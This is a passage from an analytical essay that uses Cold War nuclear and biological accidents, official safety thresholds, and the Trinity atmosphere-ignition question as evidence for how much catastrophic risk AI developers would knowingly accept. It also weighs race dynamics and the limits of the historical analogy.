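It is less clear what the organizers knew beforehand. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this excuse because the forecast for the winds that mattered was off by only about 10 degrees, well within the normal error. They concluded this despite having some reason to be lenient with the people who ran the test, since Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and Ristvet at a defense agency.

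They also reject the claim that the yield came as a complete surprise. Eleven days before the test, the designers had given the task force, at its request, an upper limit of 15 megatons. They did not expect an explosion that large but thought that safety plans should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the task force's scientists, had told his staff to position aircraft for an even larger one. The atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been almost as wide. A 7-megaton test the next month made a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes.

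The fatal error was about fallout. At a briefing the night before, officers specifically discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east. They estimated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to get there and would fall before it arrived. This was roughly true of debris carried by the lower winds they had in mind, but the fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud.

Safer methods were available. The task force fired four of the six devices in the series from barges, partly because an explosion over deep water throws up less solid debris. It put Bravo on the reef because Bravo had more measuring instruments than any other device, and these needed land. Dropping the device from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the planners thought it unsound to lose so much information. An airdrop was also dangerous because the bomber would probably have had to leave from Hawaii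 with a device that lacked the usual protection against accidental explosion. The director of Los Alamos thought taking off near Honolulu under those conditions was "a very dubious" idea.

The task force could also have moved the islanders first. In 1946, before much smaller explosions at Bikini, the United States temporarily relocated the people of Rongelap because it did not know how far the fallout would travel. In 1952 it put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship before exploding its first full-scale hydrogen device. In 1954 it relied on a forecast instead. The task force's orders also forbade firing before March 1, although everything was ready earlier and the weather on February 27 or 28 would have been somewhat better.

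The organizers knew that a hydrogen bomb close to inhabited islands could harm people, but they badly underestimated how likely this one was to do so. After the disaster, the United States greatly enlarged the danger zone and completed the other five tests that spring. Protests against fallout, including worldwide fallout, helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests.

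Officials sometimes examined a regional danger more carefully. Before the 1952 explosion, some scientists feared it might set off an underwater landslide and send a destructive wave across the Pacific. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a special meeting in Chicago where oceanographers and soil engineers discussed the danger with the task force's leaders. The experts could not rule out such a wave, but they judged a landslide too unlikely to justify any major change to the test. They recommended precautions and, if necessary, a warning to populated areas. The task force judged the risk small and went ahead.

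### Plutonium and anthrax

Two plants that made plutonium for bombs had serious accidents within two weeks of each other in 1957. At Mayak, in the Urals, the cooling system failed on a tank of highly radioactive liquid waste. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded on September 29 with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Most of the debris fell nearby, but a plume drifted about 300 kilometers across countryside where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 of them, the first about a week later and many not until the following year. Estimates of the death toll vary widely because cancers caused by the radiation are hard to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway.

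Mayak's managers almost certainly knew of the danger to the public. From 1949 the plant had poured waste into the river Techa, from which villagers drank, and by 1951 its own surveys had found heavy contamination downstream. The government was then trying to end the American lead in atomic bombs, and it put production first. The Soviet Union kept the explosion secret until 1989, though exiles and Western intelligence agencies had known of it for years.

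The British accident, at Windscale on the coast of northwest England, was a fire in a reactor. Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in a reactor's graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. The operators had to release this energy periodically by heating the graphite gently. On October 8, 1957, the release seemed to be stalling, so they heated the reactor again, but their thermometers were not in the hottest places. Two days later they found the uranium on fire. They had been running the reactor harder than its designers intended to make material for a British hydrogen bomb.

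The Windscale fire could have been much worse without the filters at the top of the reactors' chimneys, which caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction and at great expense, and engineers had called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The government destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. A later study estimated that the fire caused about 240 cancers, about 100 of them fatal. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would spoil his chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States. But the authorities never restarted either of the two reactors at the site, and Parliament set up a system for licensing and inspecting civilian reactors.

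Biological weapons put people at risk in much the same way. On April 2, 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, released anthrax spores into the air. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who later moved to the United States, one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next started work without replacing it. At least 66 people died, nearly all of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but it continued the program after the accident and moved much of the work to Kazakhstan.

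The workers who started the machinery did not know that the filter was missing, but their superiors had knowingly put an anthrax factory in a large city. Much of the Cold War record similarly combines mistakes made on the day with risks accepted years earlier, so there is often no simple answer to whether people took the risks knowingly.

### Bombers that crashed with their bombs

From about 1960 the Strategic Air Command kept some of its B-52 bombers, loaded with hydrogen bombs, in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Commanders knew that bombers sometimes crash, and they relied on the weapons' design to prevent a nuclear explosion when one did.

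In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. The plane released two nuclear bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One came down by parachute after going through most of the steps that would arm it in a real attack. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could easily have bypassed it. Others replied that the switch was there for this purpose and had worked. An explosion would have killed a great many people in North Carolina and might have spread dangerous fallout over cities to the north.

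Five years later, in January 1966, another B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over fields and houses. Another fell into the sea, and the US Navy needed almost three months to recover it. The United States shipped more than a thousand tons of Spanish soil to South Carolina for burial. In January 1968, a cabin fire brought down a bomber on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One of the crew died, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons there, and most Danes did not know that the bombers flew over it.

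The Strategic Air Command stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert almost immediately after the Thule crash. It could do this because by then the United States had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack.

### Scale, knowledge and exposure

| Case | Scale of the harm | What officials knew beforehand | Who faced the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | About 665 islanders overexposed; one fisherman dead | Possible yield, but not how far the fallout would reach | Islanders, fishermen and task force personnel |
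| Totskoye, 1954 | Unknown | Troops would cross ground near a nuclear explosion | About 45,000 soldiers, and nearby villagers |
| Mayak, 1957 | More than 10,000 people moved; deaths disputed | Earlier waste had contaminated villages | Workers and people downwind |
| Windscale, 1957 | Perhaps 100 deaths from cancer | Graphite stored energy and could overheat | Workers and people downwind |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | At least 74 deaths | The fueled missile had leaks and faults | Launch crew, engineers and their commander |
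| Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, 1961–68 | 11 airmen dead; plutonium scattered at two sites | Bombers sometimes crash | Aircrews and people below |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | The anthrax plant stood in a large city | Workers and residents |

Most estimates put the eventual death toll from Mayak below 6,000. Even 6,000 deaths would be one hundred-thousandth of the 600 million that Ellsberg thought the American war plan would cause. No accident in the table threatened a government's survival. The people in danger had rarely agreed to the risk, and most could not have objected because they had not heard of it.

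Governments nearly always continued the program after an accident. Those decisions are better evidence of their risk tolerance than the original ones, because they could no longer claim they didn't know the danger. They seem to have been willing to accept a few dozen or a few hundred deaths to stay in the race, especially if they could keep the deaths secret.

But some of these accidents might not have stayed local. The B-52 at Thule was circling there partly to watch over a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If it had crashed on the station and a bomb had exploded, officers in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and learned of a nuclear explosion at the same moment, as they might in a real attack. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but the Soviet Union also worked on smallpox, which is contagious. A 1971 smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk,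 probably caused by a weapons test, killed three people before doctors contained it. The people who ran these programs could usually count on an accident staying small, though sometimes only because of where it happened or which germ got out.

### How safe was safe enough

American officials also tried to decide what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion was acceptable. They wrote down numbers, which makes this unusually direct evidence of their risk tolerance.

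A 1955 Army study looked at how often floods, earthquakes and tornadoes had struck the United States, and proposed tolerating accidental nuclear explosions about as often as natural disasters that did similar damage. This gave a yearly limit of a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident somewhere in the country, and a 1 in 125 chance for an atomic bomb. The atomic bomb limit would allow about an 8 percent chance of at least one accidental explosion every ten years.

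Two years later a study by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which looked after nuclear weapons for the military, suggested that each hydrogen bomb should have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during ten years in storage. With 10,000 such bombs in storage, the chance that at least one would explode in that time is about 1 in 1,000. Once crews had taken the weapons out and loaded them onto aircraft, the study's limits allowed roughly a one-in-five chance per decade of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident.

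The military later became much stricter. In March 1968, two months after Thule, Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set the standards that new American weapons have had to meet since. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a crash, fire or other abnormal event, it must be below one in a million. If a bullet or an impact sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

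The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If all of them had exactly met the standard for normal conditions, the chance of an accidental explosion over their lifetimes would have been about 1 in 33,000. For the four bombs at Thule, the combined chance under the standard for accidents would have been about 4 in a million. But these standards were requirements for new designs. Older weapons that did not meet them stayed in service for another two decades, some on aircraft ready for takeoff, because replacing them was expensive and commanders gave it a low priority.

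The limits fit the view that officials thought mainly about local accidents, since the Army had assessed a nuclear explosion as if it were a kind of flood. They are less reassuring about how officials would treat a greater danger. Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere, three in a million, is slightly looser than Walske's for a single bomb in a single crash. If acceptable risk had fallen in proportion to the harm, the limit for destroying the world would have been thousands of times stricter. The two men had different jobs, decades apart, and Compton may have named his figure casually. Still, the comparison suggests that people choose a number that sounds very small and do not adjust it much for the size of the possible harm.

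Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace modern limits on risk to the same period. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear power industry should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk of everyday life, and should aim for 0.1. He distinguished the risk to one individual from the risk to society, which is greater when many people may die at once. This distinction matters for AI because a technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone poses the same risk to each person as one that reliably kills 100 people per million each year. Both are barely tolerable under Starr's individual limit, even though the first could end humanity.

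Starr also held that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let the public's representatives decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of making that decision themselves and using talk of an arms race to loosen the limits. They have a point about the companies, but they describe the Cold War rather too favorably. Starr's figures were for power stations, whereas the military set its limits for bombs in secret, without giving the people of Goldsboro a say.

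### Locks on the weapons

Permissive action links, the code locks on warheads, are meant to stop a person who wants to set off a bomb. The switches that prevent a bomb from exploding in a crash don't protect against this. Stafford and colleagues note that the operator would receive the code only in a crisis.

The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960. They found allied aircraft ready for takeoff with American nuclear bombs aboard, sometimes with only one American sentry with a rifle to stop an unauthorized flight. Sandia developed a lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early ones were mechanical combination locks with only a few digits. Later versions sit inside the weapon, interrupt the arming circuit, and can disable the weapon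 if someone enters too many wrong codes.

A lock can also prevent a legitimate launch, if the code fails to arrive or the general who holds it is dead. The military therefore accepted locks much more readily on weapons that allies might seize than on its own main forces. The Navy put none on its submarine missiles during the Cold War, and relied instead on launch procedures that required several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Even if Blair is wrong, the military clearly valued safety less when it might have reduced readiness for war, although unauthorized use could have started a war that nobody in Washington wanted.

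### Whether people are more careful when they would die too

In most of these accidents, the people who made the decisions were somewhere else, but the builders of a superintelligence could not escape a global catastrophe. This is an important reason for Shah's optimism. He told AI Impacts that AI developers are likely to be careful because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. In 2019 he put the chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans at roughly 90 percent, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. His optimism rested less on developers' self-interest than on his expectation that AI would improve gradually, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

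Shah thought this made nuclear deterrence a bad comparison, because a nuclear threat works by hurting the other side, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt whoever caused it. After the interview came out, a reader objected that in mutually assured destruction both sides die too. Shah clarified that launching a nuclear weapon does not in itself harm the country that launches it. The harm comes from retaliation, and in 1945 nobody could retaliate. Countries therefore had a strong reason to want the bomb first, which started a race that later trapped both sides. An uncontrollable AI, Shah argued, would destroy its builder even if no enemy responded, so there is no advantage in building one first. The reader accepted this as a reason to expect less of a race, but still thought the history of deterrence gave some evidence that states will risk their own survival.

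In the discussion of Shah's earlier comment, someone had suggested that each side might keep adding a little risk to get ahead, until both had abandoned caution. Shah replied with an example. Suppose I am running a 99 percent risk of disaster and my rival, slightly ahead, is running 98 percent. If I drop out, my rival can slow down and finish the work at a risk of about 1 percent. If I value disaster at 0 and my own victory at 1, as before, continuing is worth at most 0.01 to me. Dropping out is worth 0.99*b*, where *b* is again the value of my rival's victory. I should therefore drop out unless I value that victory at less than about a hundredth of my own.

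The other person agreed, but pointed out that the contest then resembles a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way first. Shah's example also assumes that each side knows how much risk it is taking. A team that estimates its risk at 2 percent when it is really 99 percent has no reason to drop out.

The accidents are rough evidence against the shared-fate argument. Nedelin sat beside the missile that killed him. In 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction, using only a screwdriver to hold the parts of the assembly apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The same core had killed another physicist the year before, so Slotin knew what could happen. Both men had strong selfish reasons to be careful, but they seem to have thought that an accident would not happen to them.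 However, a list of accidents is a biased sample, because it seldom includes people whom the danger made careful.

Nuclear war offers better support. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and once both superpowers could destroy each other, fear of retaliation surely helped prevent it. Other factors mattered too, since the United States refrained from using them in Korea, when the Soviet Union could hardly have reached American cities.

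Shared fate also gives less protection than one might expect because many people will knowingly risk their own lives. Neil Armstrong said that before the first Moon landing he had thought his crew had a 90 percent chance of getting home. He accepted the 10 percent risk of death, and many pilots would gladly have taken his place. An AI developer who was as brave as Armstrong, wanted to succeed just as badly and considered only his own life would accept a 10 percent risk of human extinction, because his own death would be equally bad for him whether or not 8 billion other people died too.

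If he gave each of those people a thousandth of the weight he gives himself, the loss would be about 8 million times as large, and his limit would fall to about 1 in 80 million. Nearly all the caution that a risk to humanity calls for has to come from concern for other people. The officers who discussed Rongelap by name the night before Bravo had some of that concern too.

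## The view that the analogy predicts little

Both readings of the Cold War assume that we can learn something about AI companies from the behavior of presidents, generals and bomb designers. A skeptic can reject both because nuclear weapons and AI systems differ in who builds them, why they build them and how a catastrophe would happen. Perhaps neither Kennedy's gamble nor Compton's caution helps much in predicting what risks an AI developer would accept.

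### What scholars use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some cover the first years of atomic energy, when scientists and politicians were still deciding how to handle it. Others cover strategy between rival states, treaties and international agencies, or domestic safety rules. Nearly all of them deal with questions about what governments should do, such as whether an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants could inspect AI projects, or whether governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium.

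None of these four groups of works is mainly about how large a risk a developer would knowingly accept, partly because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations. The model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines an arms race with a patent race, probably comes closest. So the analogy may be popular for reasons that have little to do with whether it predicts risk-taking.

The works themselves list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, which is easier to copy and harder to inspect than a bomb, and it is improving much faster than nuclear weapons did. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments took control of nuclear technology early. There is also no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the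 economy.

They also admit that the evidence is thin. There was only one Cold War, and nobody can rerun it with different leaders to see whether they would have taken the same risks. The record may be biased too, partly because survivors wrote it.

Hatz still defends the comparison, but for purposes that don't require the two cases to be alike. It gives people a vocabulary, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead in atomic energy, and a rival might reject an AI treaty for the same reason. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, which is a reason not to put off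 safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep a project ahead. Finally, statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes equally drastic proposals for AI more credible.

Someone could accept all of this and still have no idea whether the head of an AI company would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Hatz's defense is therefore compatible with the skeptic's view, at least about prediction.

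### Which way the differences push

Some differences between AI developers and Cold War governments would make the developers more cautious, and others would make them less cautious, so listing the differences doesn't tell us how much risk developers would take either. If every difference made them more cautious, the Cold War would at least give us an upper limit on that risk, or a lower limit if every difference made them less cautious. Other differences, such as how easily inspectors could find a hidden project, matter a great deal for treaties but have little to do with risk tolerance.

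Private ownership is an example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that companies weigh risks and rewards differently from governments, and suggests that companies may give too little weight to national interests. Limited liability makes this worse. If a company worth $1 trillion causes an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, a tenth of the harm. In the earlier inequality, where a developer goes ahead as long as *p* < *qL* / *D*, this divides *D* by ten and makes the developer willing to accept ten times the risk. Limited liability matters less for a disaster that would also kill the shareholders. Companies also answer to courts and regulators, whereas the Strategic Air Command answered to almost nobody outside the government. The contrast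 between companies and governments fits the United States better than China, because private investment drives American AI and state planning drives Chinese AI, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026).

The stakes of losing also differ. Cold War leaders feared conquest, or at least said they did, but a company that loses to another mostly loses customers and investors. If *L* is a tenth as large, so is the acceptable risk. This should make companies more cautious, unless they see their business rivalry as a struggle for national survival. Some people in the industry talk as if it were one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

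But AI also promises profits, and perhaps cures for diseases, even if nobody else is working on it, whereas a government without enemies would have had almost no reason to build a hydrogen bomb. On the earlier scale from 0 for disaster to 1 for success, a developer who values a world without advanced AI at 0.95 will accept a risk of disaster of up to 5 percent even without a rival. We can learn very little from the Cold War about gambles of this kind, because the people who took risks then nearly always had a rival.

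Disagreement about the danger makes disaster more likely without making anyone more tolerant of risk. After Hiroshima, no serious person doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. By contrast, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. An official who doubts that AGI is imminent may do little to prevent a loss of control, but he is hardly accepting the risk knowingly.

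In an invented example, five developers are each considering a project with a true 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and none of them would accept more than 2 percent. They estimate the risk at 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. Four hold back and the most optimistic goes ahead, so the world runs a 10 percent risk that none of them would knowingly have accepted. This is the "unilateralist's curse" that Rendall and colleagues fear in AI development. Finding that Cold War leaders were cautious would not rule it out, because all five developers in the example are cautious too.

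The contrast with the Cold War is only partial, because officials then also disagreed about whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. The danger from AI may also be becoming less controversial. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take this as the journal's own opinion, and that it did not call for slowing down. A few days later President Trump met Xi Jinping and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

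Nuclear risk also differed from AI risk in that it could be useful to the people who took it. The economist Thomas Schelling described threats that leave something to chance, in which a country gets its way by letting a crisis become dangerous for both sides. The risk of war over Cuba frightened Khrushchev as well as Kennedy, which was partly why Khrushchev gave in. A developer who risks losing control of an AI system gains time, but the risk itself is only a disadvantage, much as Shah argued. We should therefore expect developers to accept less risk than Kennedy did. However, nuclear war would normally have needed somebody to give an order, and that person could have refused. A loss of control may not require any such decision, so a company could cause one without ever deciding to.

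Finally, people who work on AI can leave, and they can usually say why. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb project to worry about, but he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. The next summer, some 70 scientists on the project signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilárd about the use of the bomb against Japan, but it never reached President Truman. AI researchers, by contrast, have signed public letters, including the one on which Zhao left his comment. The freedom to leave and speak out ought to make reckless projects harder to run, because outsiders hear about the danger and managers may lose people they need.

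But employees leaving does not always slow a race. As Transformer recounts, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress left and founded Anthropic, adding another company to the race. A company that loses its most worried employees may also become less careful. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to increase secrecy, which would make AI projects more like Los Alamos.

Nobody knows how large any of these effects is. Limited liability and disbelief might outweigh smaller stakes and outspoken employees, or the reverse. This is the best argument for the skeptic's view, because without knowing the sizes of the effects, we can't adjust the Cold War record to get a figure for AI.

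### Races that were partly imagined

Another reason to be wary of the precedents is that some of the best-known Cold War gambles, and the Manhattan Project before them, were responses to a competitor who was barely competing.

In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had tried to keep it secret, but he feared a German monopoly more than an American bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, so the fear was reasonable. By the summer of 1942, however, the German government had decided against a full-scale bomb program because the work would take years, probably too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labor and materials. The American project was just then becoming enormous, and at its peak it used about 0.4 percent of national income.

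The missile gap was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, worked long hours on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg realized that the Soviet Union could have built many more and had chosen not to, which was hard to reconcile with his belief that it was determined to conquer the world.

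People now ask whether the race with China is another such case. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the American alarm over Sputnik with the alarm in January 2025 over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, has written that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

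Transformer's article, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that regulation would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests made the same argument in 2024. Meanwhile, China's main AI plan did not mention AGI, and its government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would probably require.

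Commercial motives only partly explain the Cold War framing. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that it comes largely from officials and policy experts who have come to see AI as a matter of national security. A claim can also be true even if somebody profits from it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but denies that China has lost interest in AGI. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the heads of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about systems that improve themselves, and one company, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks these companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description may therefore be going out of date, though company ambitions are still far from being a national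 program.

If the race is mostly imaginary, there is a strong reason not to join it, but people may still take risks for it because they act on what they believe. Karl Mueller makes this point about war in his essay for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

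The historical mistakes had real consequences. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that there was no missile gap. That left the Soviet Union far behind, which was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. In the 1970s Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was secretly making biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. That belief helped justify the Soviet program behind the Sverdlovsk leak.

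If anything, a mistaken race is better evidence about the effect of fear than a real one, because there is no actual threat to explain what people did. It also suggests that learning the truth may not help much. Only Rotblat left Los Alamos over the news about Germany. By then the rest had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and their own interest in finishing the work.

These cases do weaken the idea that competition forces people to gamble regardless of what they believe. If the pressure to gamble comes from beliefs, better intelligence or less lobbying might reduce it. Predicting what AI developers will do would then require knowing what they believe about their rivals in 2026, which we can't learn from histories of the 1950s.

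### How much a precedent should change our minds

We can make "predicts little" more exact with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI developers would knowingly run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. She then reads about a Cold War government that took a grave risk to stay ahead. To weigh this evidence, she can ask how likely she would have thought she was to find such a case before she read the history. If developers would run the risk, that is probably because rivals tend to gamble, so her probability of finding such a case would have been 0.8. If developers wouldn't, it might still have been 0.5, because governments and companies differ. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6.

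Her starting probability of 30 percent is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 4.8 to 7, which is a probability of 4.8 / 11.8, or about 41 percent. The precedent raises her estimate, but she still thinks that developers probably wouldn't do it.

Direct evidence can change her estimate much more. Suppose she learns something about the developers themselves, such as how they acted when they believed the danger was real, and this evidence is five times as probable if they would run the risk as if they wouldn't. The odds become 15 to 7, and the probability rises from 30 percent to about 68 percent. The table shows the result for people who start with other opinions. It also shows the effect of five truly independent precedents, which would multiply the odds by 1.6 five times, or by about 10.5 in total.

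| Starting probability | After one precedent (ratio 1.6) | After direct evidence (ratio 5) | After five independent precedents (ratio 10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 21% | 36% |
| 30% | 41% | 68% | 82% |
| 60% | 71% | 88% | 94% |

The ratio for local accidents should be lower than 1.6, because people who would never endanger humanity may still march soldiers toward a nuclear explosion or repair a missile with its tanks full. If she would have given such accidents a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.85 in the other, the ratio is about 1.06, and her estimate rises only from 30 to 31 percent.

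Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if each episode would still be informative after we had learned about the others. This limits how much the last column of the table supports relying on the Cold War, even though the record contains far more than five episodes. The crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, for example, all followed from the airborne alert, so someone who knows about that policy already knows most of what she could learn from the crashes about the risks commanders were willing to take.

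The same is true on a larger scale. Suppose that all five episodes have a single cause, which is that the leaders of the two superpowers were ready to gamble. She would expect to find such leaders with a probability of 0.8 if AI developers would run the risk and 0.5 if they wouldn't. The first episode reveals that the leaders were gamblers. Given that, she should expect the next four episodes whatever AI developers are like, so each has a ratio of 1. Her probability that AI developers would run the risk therefore stays at 41 percent instead of rising to 82.

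In practice, one episode would leave her uncertain about the leaders, and further cases would make her surer. But even complete certainty about them could not raise the ratio above 1.6. The limit comes from the weak inference from Cold War leaders to AI developers, which more Cold War cases would not strengthen.

The real episodes were not quite so dependent on one another. The Soviet and American governments made their decisions separately, and Kennedy in 1962 faced a different choice from the planners of Castle Bravo. But the episodes all belonged to one rivalry, in which each side watched and often copied the other, so a hundred of them might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

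Evidence from outside that rivalry would add more. For instance, Boeing hurried to sell its 737 MAX because Airbus had a new fuel-efficient airliner, and did not tell pilots about a system that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing was a private company in a commercial race, so it resembled an AI developer in ways the Strategic Air Command did not, but the harm it risked was local.

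## Tests that were feared to endanger the whole world

A test that its own organizers thought might kill everyone would change estimates of what AI developers will risk much more than another bomber crash would, whether the organizers ran the test or called it off. The usual example is Trinity, the test in Zhao's comment. The evidence about it consists of a few documents from the 1940s and a larger number of accounts that participants gave later, often after decades, which do not always agree with the documents.

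### Trinity

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, met with a small group of theorists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether the same heat might ignite the atmosphere, since nitrogen nuclei can also fuse if they collide hard enough.

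Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on vacation at a lake. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to that summer. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) puts it a year later, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's account. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled agreeing that the calculations must continue, and that nobody should ever build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

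Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars, looked at the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the question to Emil Konopinski, who made more detailed calculations. Robert Serber, another of the Berkeley theorists, remembered that the worry got into a document that went to Washington, so officials kept noticing it and asking about it. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. Both could be right if the document stayed with the people who managed the project.

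All of this comes from recollection. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but historians know of it mainly from references in other sources. The mood on the day is better documented. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the project, said the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people had been joking about a few minutes earlier. Enrico Fermi had offered to take bets on it. Bethe said that Fermi only wanted to relieve the tension, but according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, some of the soldiers guarding the site were frightened enough to ask for other duties.

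The document hardest to reconcile with Bethe's account is a letter that Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945. Teller said there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. But he wrote the letter only three months after the test, whereas Bethe told Horgan 46 years later that he had been completely certain.

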